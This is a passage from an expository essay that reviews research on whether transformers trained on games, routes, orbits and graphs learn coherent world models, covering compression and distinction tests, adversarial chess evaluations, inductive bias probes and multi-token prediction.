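Two boards can allow the same moves for many turns before a sequence is legal on only one of them. Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations, an approach based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. They count a model as allowing a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1 per cent. Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after only one of them. The model that ignores the Connect-4 board treats all histories alike, so it passes the compression test but fails the distinction test.

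They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest path for each trip, another from shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100 per cent of the time.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
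|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression score (true map: 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction recall (true map: 1) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
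| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The shortest-path training routes average about 40 tokens, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two thirds of such routes would have none. The network completed 69 per cent, which suggests that a single forced turn was enough to make it fail on almost any route.

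Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that best fitted the routes generated by the random-walk network. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors alone don't explain the network's faulty map.

The variety of the routes seems to have mattered more than the amount of training. The network trained on noisy shortest paths had about 14 times as many training tokens and 17 times as many parameters as the first network, but it did no better on the compression test. Similarly, an Othello network trained on synthetic games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Perfect routes include no recoveries from wrong turns, so the training loss doesn't measure whether a network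 can recover from one.

This also suggests an objection to the distinction test. An ideal predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would fail to "allow" many legal continuations. The objection doesn't explain the low compression scores. Two shortest paths that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should continue in the same way, apart from ties. But the compression test is strict, because a continuation whose probability is 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after the other counts as a difference. (Vafa and colleagues also tried other thresholds.)

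### Forcing an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking only at the move a chess model ranks highest. Their strongest adversary plays against the model and always chooses the legal move that leads the model to give the highest probability to a single illegal reply. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest sets of games chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time.

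The adversary forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against a model trained on 10 million random games. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in just under 40 per cent of games, but in 86 per cent when each game began with 60 random moves. It succeeded less often against models trained on more games, though many of them suddenly became unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the maximum length in training.

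Another adversary was designed to make a linear probe misread the board. It forced some illegal moves from the model trained on human games, but about four fifths of them were illegal even on the board that the probe recovered from that model. The model made these moves even though its activations contained enough information to rule them out. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has little causal role. However, their probes read the last layer, so an earlier layer could have used the board in a way they didn't test. The edits to Othello-GPT's board described at the start did change the model's moves.

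Performing well against an adversary that searches for the worst case is much harder than achieving low average loss. Still, if a network had learned the rules of chess and applied them to the board, starting from an unfamiliar position shouldn't have made much difference.

### What a network does with a new task

Different models can make equally good predictions, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) try to tell such models apart by training them on a small set of examples from a new task. Such a set never determines the answers to all other cases, so a learner has to extrapolate. Its tendency to extrapolate one way rather than another is its inductive bias.

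Their test, the inductive bias probe, uses many small made-up tasks whose answers depend only on the true state. In Othello, for example, they assign each board a 0 or a 1 at random, train the network further on a few labeled games, and check its answers on other games. If the network extrapolates from the board, two games that reach the same board should get the same answer, and games that reach different boards should often get different ones.

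Vafa and colleagues first applied the idea to planetary orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated positions, and its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and its answers were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted those answers with nonsensical ones such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the two masses, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. When the learner was given the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the program found Newton's law every time.

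Some of this failure may come from the test. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so even a perfect predictor of orbits would have little need to encode that mass. A formula search will also return some formula even if the network's answers are mostly noise, so finding five odd formulas doesn't show that the network learned five laws. But three of the five formulas left out the distance from the sun, which a network could compute from the positions.

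Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the original study turned positions into tokens. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. The network learned this only partly. A linear map from the token vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a network that represents positions imprecisely can't calculate distances accurately.

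Liu and colleagues gave new transformers exact coordinates and added some noise during training to make the models more robust. What the models learned depended on how many past positions they could use.

| Positions in context | Force (R² of linear probe) | Shape of the ellipse (R² of linear probe) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network given two positions seems to have computed the force, as Newton would, while the one given a hundred seems to have fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. The second network predicted more accurately but represented the force less precisely. It still modeled the source, because the shape of an orbit is a fact about the source that stays the same throughout the sequence, as a document's author does. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the Newtonian solution would carry over to situations very unlike the training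 data. They used probes without interventions, so they haven't shown that either network relied on these quantities.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Next-token training on Othello gave the transformer no better bias towards the board than random parameters did. Its score for giving the same answer to games that reached the same board was 0.703 with training and 0.708 without. Its score for separating different boards fell from 0.843 to 0.624 with training.

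When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board often had the same legal moves as the real one. In the made-up tasks, all five kinds of network they tested were more likely to give two different boards the same answer if the boards had the same legal moves.

We would expect this from the theory of optimal prediction when the score is based on a single token. Causal states distinguish pasts by their predictions for the whole future, but predicting only the next token doesn't require separating pasts that give the same probabilities for that token. If players choose at random among the legal moves, the coarsest grouping that still allows optimal next-token prediction puts together all boards with the same legal moves.

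As with the zero-one-random process, a recurrent network that stored only the information needed to predict the next token would soon make wrong predictions, so the recurrent networks in the study must have stored more than a list of legal moves. For these networks, at least, grouping by legal moves is a tendency in how they extrapolate, not a full description of what they store.

### A cheat that training teaches

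In the examples so far, a wrong structure adds little to the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe a task on which training fails to achieve a large and seemingly easy reduction in loss.

Suppose a graph has two branches from node 5, one through 2 and 8 to 1, and the other through 7 and 4 to 6. The network gets the links in random order, along with the start (5) and the goal (6), and has to write the path 5, 7, 4, 6. Working backwards from 6 makes this easy, since only 4 leads to 6, only 7 leads to 4, and only 5 leads to 7.

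But training uses teacher forcing, which means the network predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens. To predict the 4, it can ignore the goal and look up the one link that leads out of 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. The cheat works for every step except the first, where the network has to choose a branch.

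Once the network has learned the cheat, it can learn to search backwards only from the loss on the first step. As with inverting a hash, that loss falls only if the network completes the search. A network that traces the path back from 6 to 4 and then makes a mistake still can't predict which branch to take.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba on 200,000 such graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about one divided by the number of branches, or 50 per cent with two branches and 10 per cent with ten. Given a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. With two branches, guessing the first step gives a loss of 0.69 nats on a token that an ideal predictor would get right every time. So premise 3 can fail even when the missing knowledge would greatly reduce the loss. The networks were capable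 of the task, because they learned it when the training paths were written in reverse.

The failure on star graphs differs from the common complaint, made by Yann LeCun among others, that small errors build up as a model writes. With a 1 per cent chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error. But such a model might still have learned good next-token probabilities, and a program that checks its work could correct the errors. On the star graphs, the learned probabilities are wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that models fail in the same way on stories, where a writer may need to plan a later event before writing an earlier one, but they didn't test this.

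Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls the wider claim "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". Small changes to the training examples made the task learnable with ordinary next-token prediction. One change was to sometimes ask for the path to a node partway along a branch. Finding the path to a nearby node takes only one or two backward steps, so learning part of the search already improves the network's predictions. Mixing paths of different lengths and hiding some of the earlier tokens also worked. Some networks learned to solve star graphs by training on trees, even though training on star graphs themselves had failed.

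None of these fixes kept working well as the graphs grew, and Frydenlund tested graphs with at most five branches. But the fixes support the view that the original task is unusually hard to learn. Ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, and a network can learn from the easy ones first.

### When training adds structure

Next-token training also succeeds on star graphs if the network memorises the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues used one very large graph for all their examples and never listed its links in the prompt. The network learned the links one at a time, in both directions, along with complete paths to some of the endpoints. It could then write paths to other endpoints, which it had seen in training only as separate links.

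This is surprising, because following a chain of memorised links should be as hard to learn as following links in a prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the positions of the network's vectors for the nodes reflected distances in the graph, even between nodes that never appeared together in training, so finding a path is more like moving towards a place on a map.

A lookup table would have fitted the memorised links equally well, so training doesn't always produce the least structure that fits the data. The map-like arrangement appeared even when it was no more compact than a table, and even without any paths in the training data, so neither limited space nor the path-finding task explains it. In a much simpler model, the researchers traced it to a bias that arises naturally when training minimises cross-entropy loss, but they did not explain why it happens in transformers.

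### Predicting several tokens

Multi-token prediction gives the network extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead. The network uses them only during training and still writes one token at a time afterwards. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that predicting one extra token raised accuracy on two-branch star graphs from 50 to 100 per cent with 500,000 training examples. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent for every amount of data and size of network tested.

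They prove how this works for a simplified two-layer transformer and paths of three nodes. At the first step, the extra output has to predict the goal, which is easy because the goal is already in the prompt. This trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then search backwards from the goal to the node that leads to it.

To check whether the benefit of multi-token prediction came only from blocking the Clever Hans cheat, Huang and colleagues used trees that branch at every step, where the cheat doesn't work. Ordinary training now improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. On a logic puzzle that requires making each variable true or false so that every condition holds, accuracy rose from 10.4 per cent with ordinary training to 87.5 per cent when the network predicted seven tokens. On Countdown, it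 rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent.

The gains on the shortest-path taxi routes were small too. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that predicting eight tokens raised the compression score from 0.108 to 0.114, and the share of valid routes with a 1 per cent chance of detours from 69.2 to 71.6 per cent. Adding a loss that ties the predictions to the network's own later vectors raised these to 0.143 and 73.3 per cent. By comparison, the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on random walks had a compression score of 0.50. Teoh and colleagues got larger improvements from multi-token and next-latent prediction, but their routes were already random.

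Multi-token prediction can also teach a model false links. Suppose the only paths in the training data are A to C to E and B to D to E. Zhong and colleagues found that training a small linear model to predict two steps ahead strengthened the link from A to D because D leads to E, even though A is never followed by D in the data. In transformers trained on random graphs, predicting four tokens raised the probability of such a false link about fourfold, though only to 0.01 per cent.

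### Small networks and narrow data

Apart from the multi-token loss, most of these failures come from networks with at most 1.5 billion parameters, trained only on routes, moves or orbits. Defenders of the world-model argument can reasonably reply that a large language model trains on far more varied text, and the results for random walks and synthetic games suggest that variety helps a lot. Scale seems to help when partial progress lowers the loss, as it does on the branching trees, but it did not help ordinary training on the star graphs.

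The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues includes one test of general language models, using puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But its compression score was only 0.21, meaning that when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it usually accepted different further clues after each. More accurate models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-3.5 solved 83 per cent of the puzzles and had a compression score of 0.33, while Llama 3 70B solved 98 per cent and scored 0.25. These models are now old, and they had also been trained to follow instructions, so their answers may not reflect the probabilities they learned from text, but narrow training data can't explain their inconsistency.
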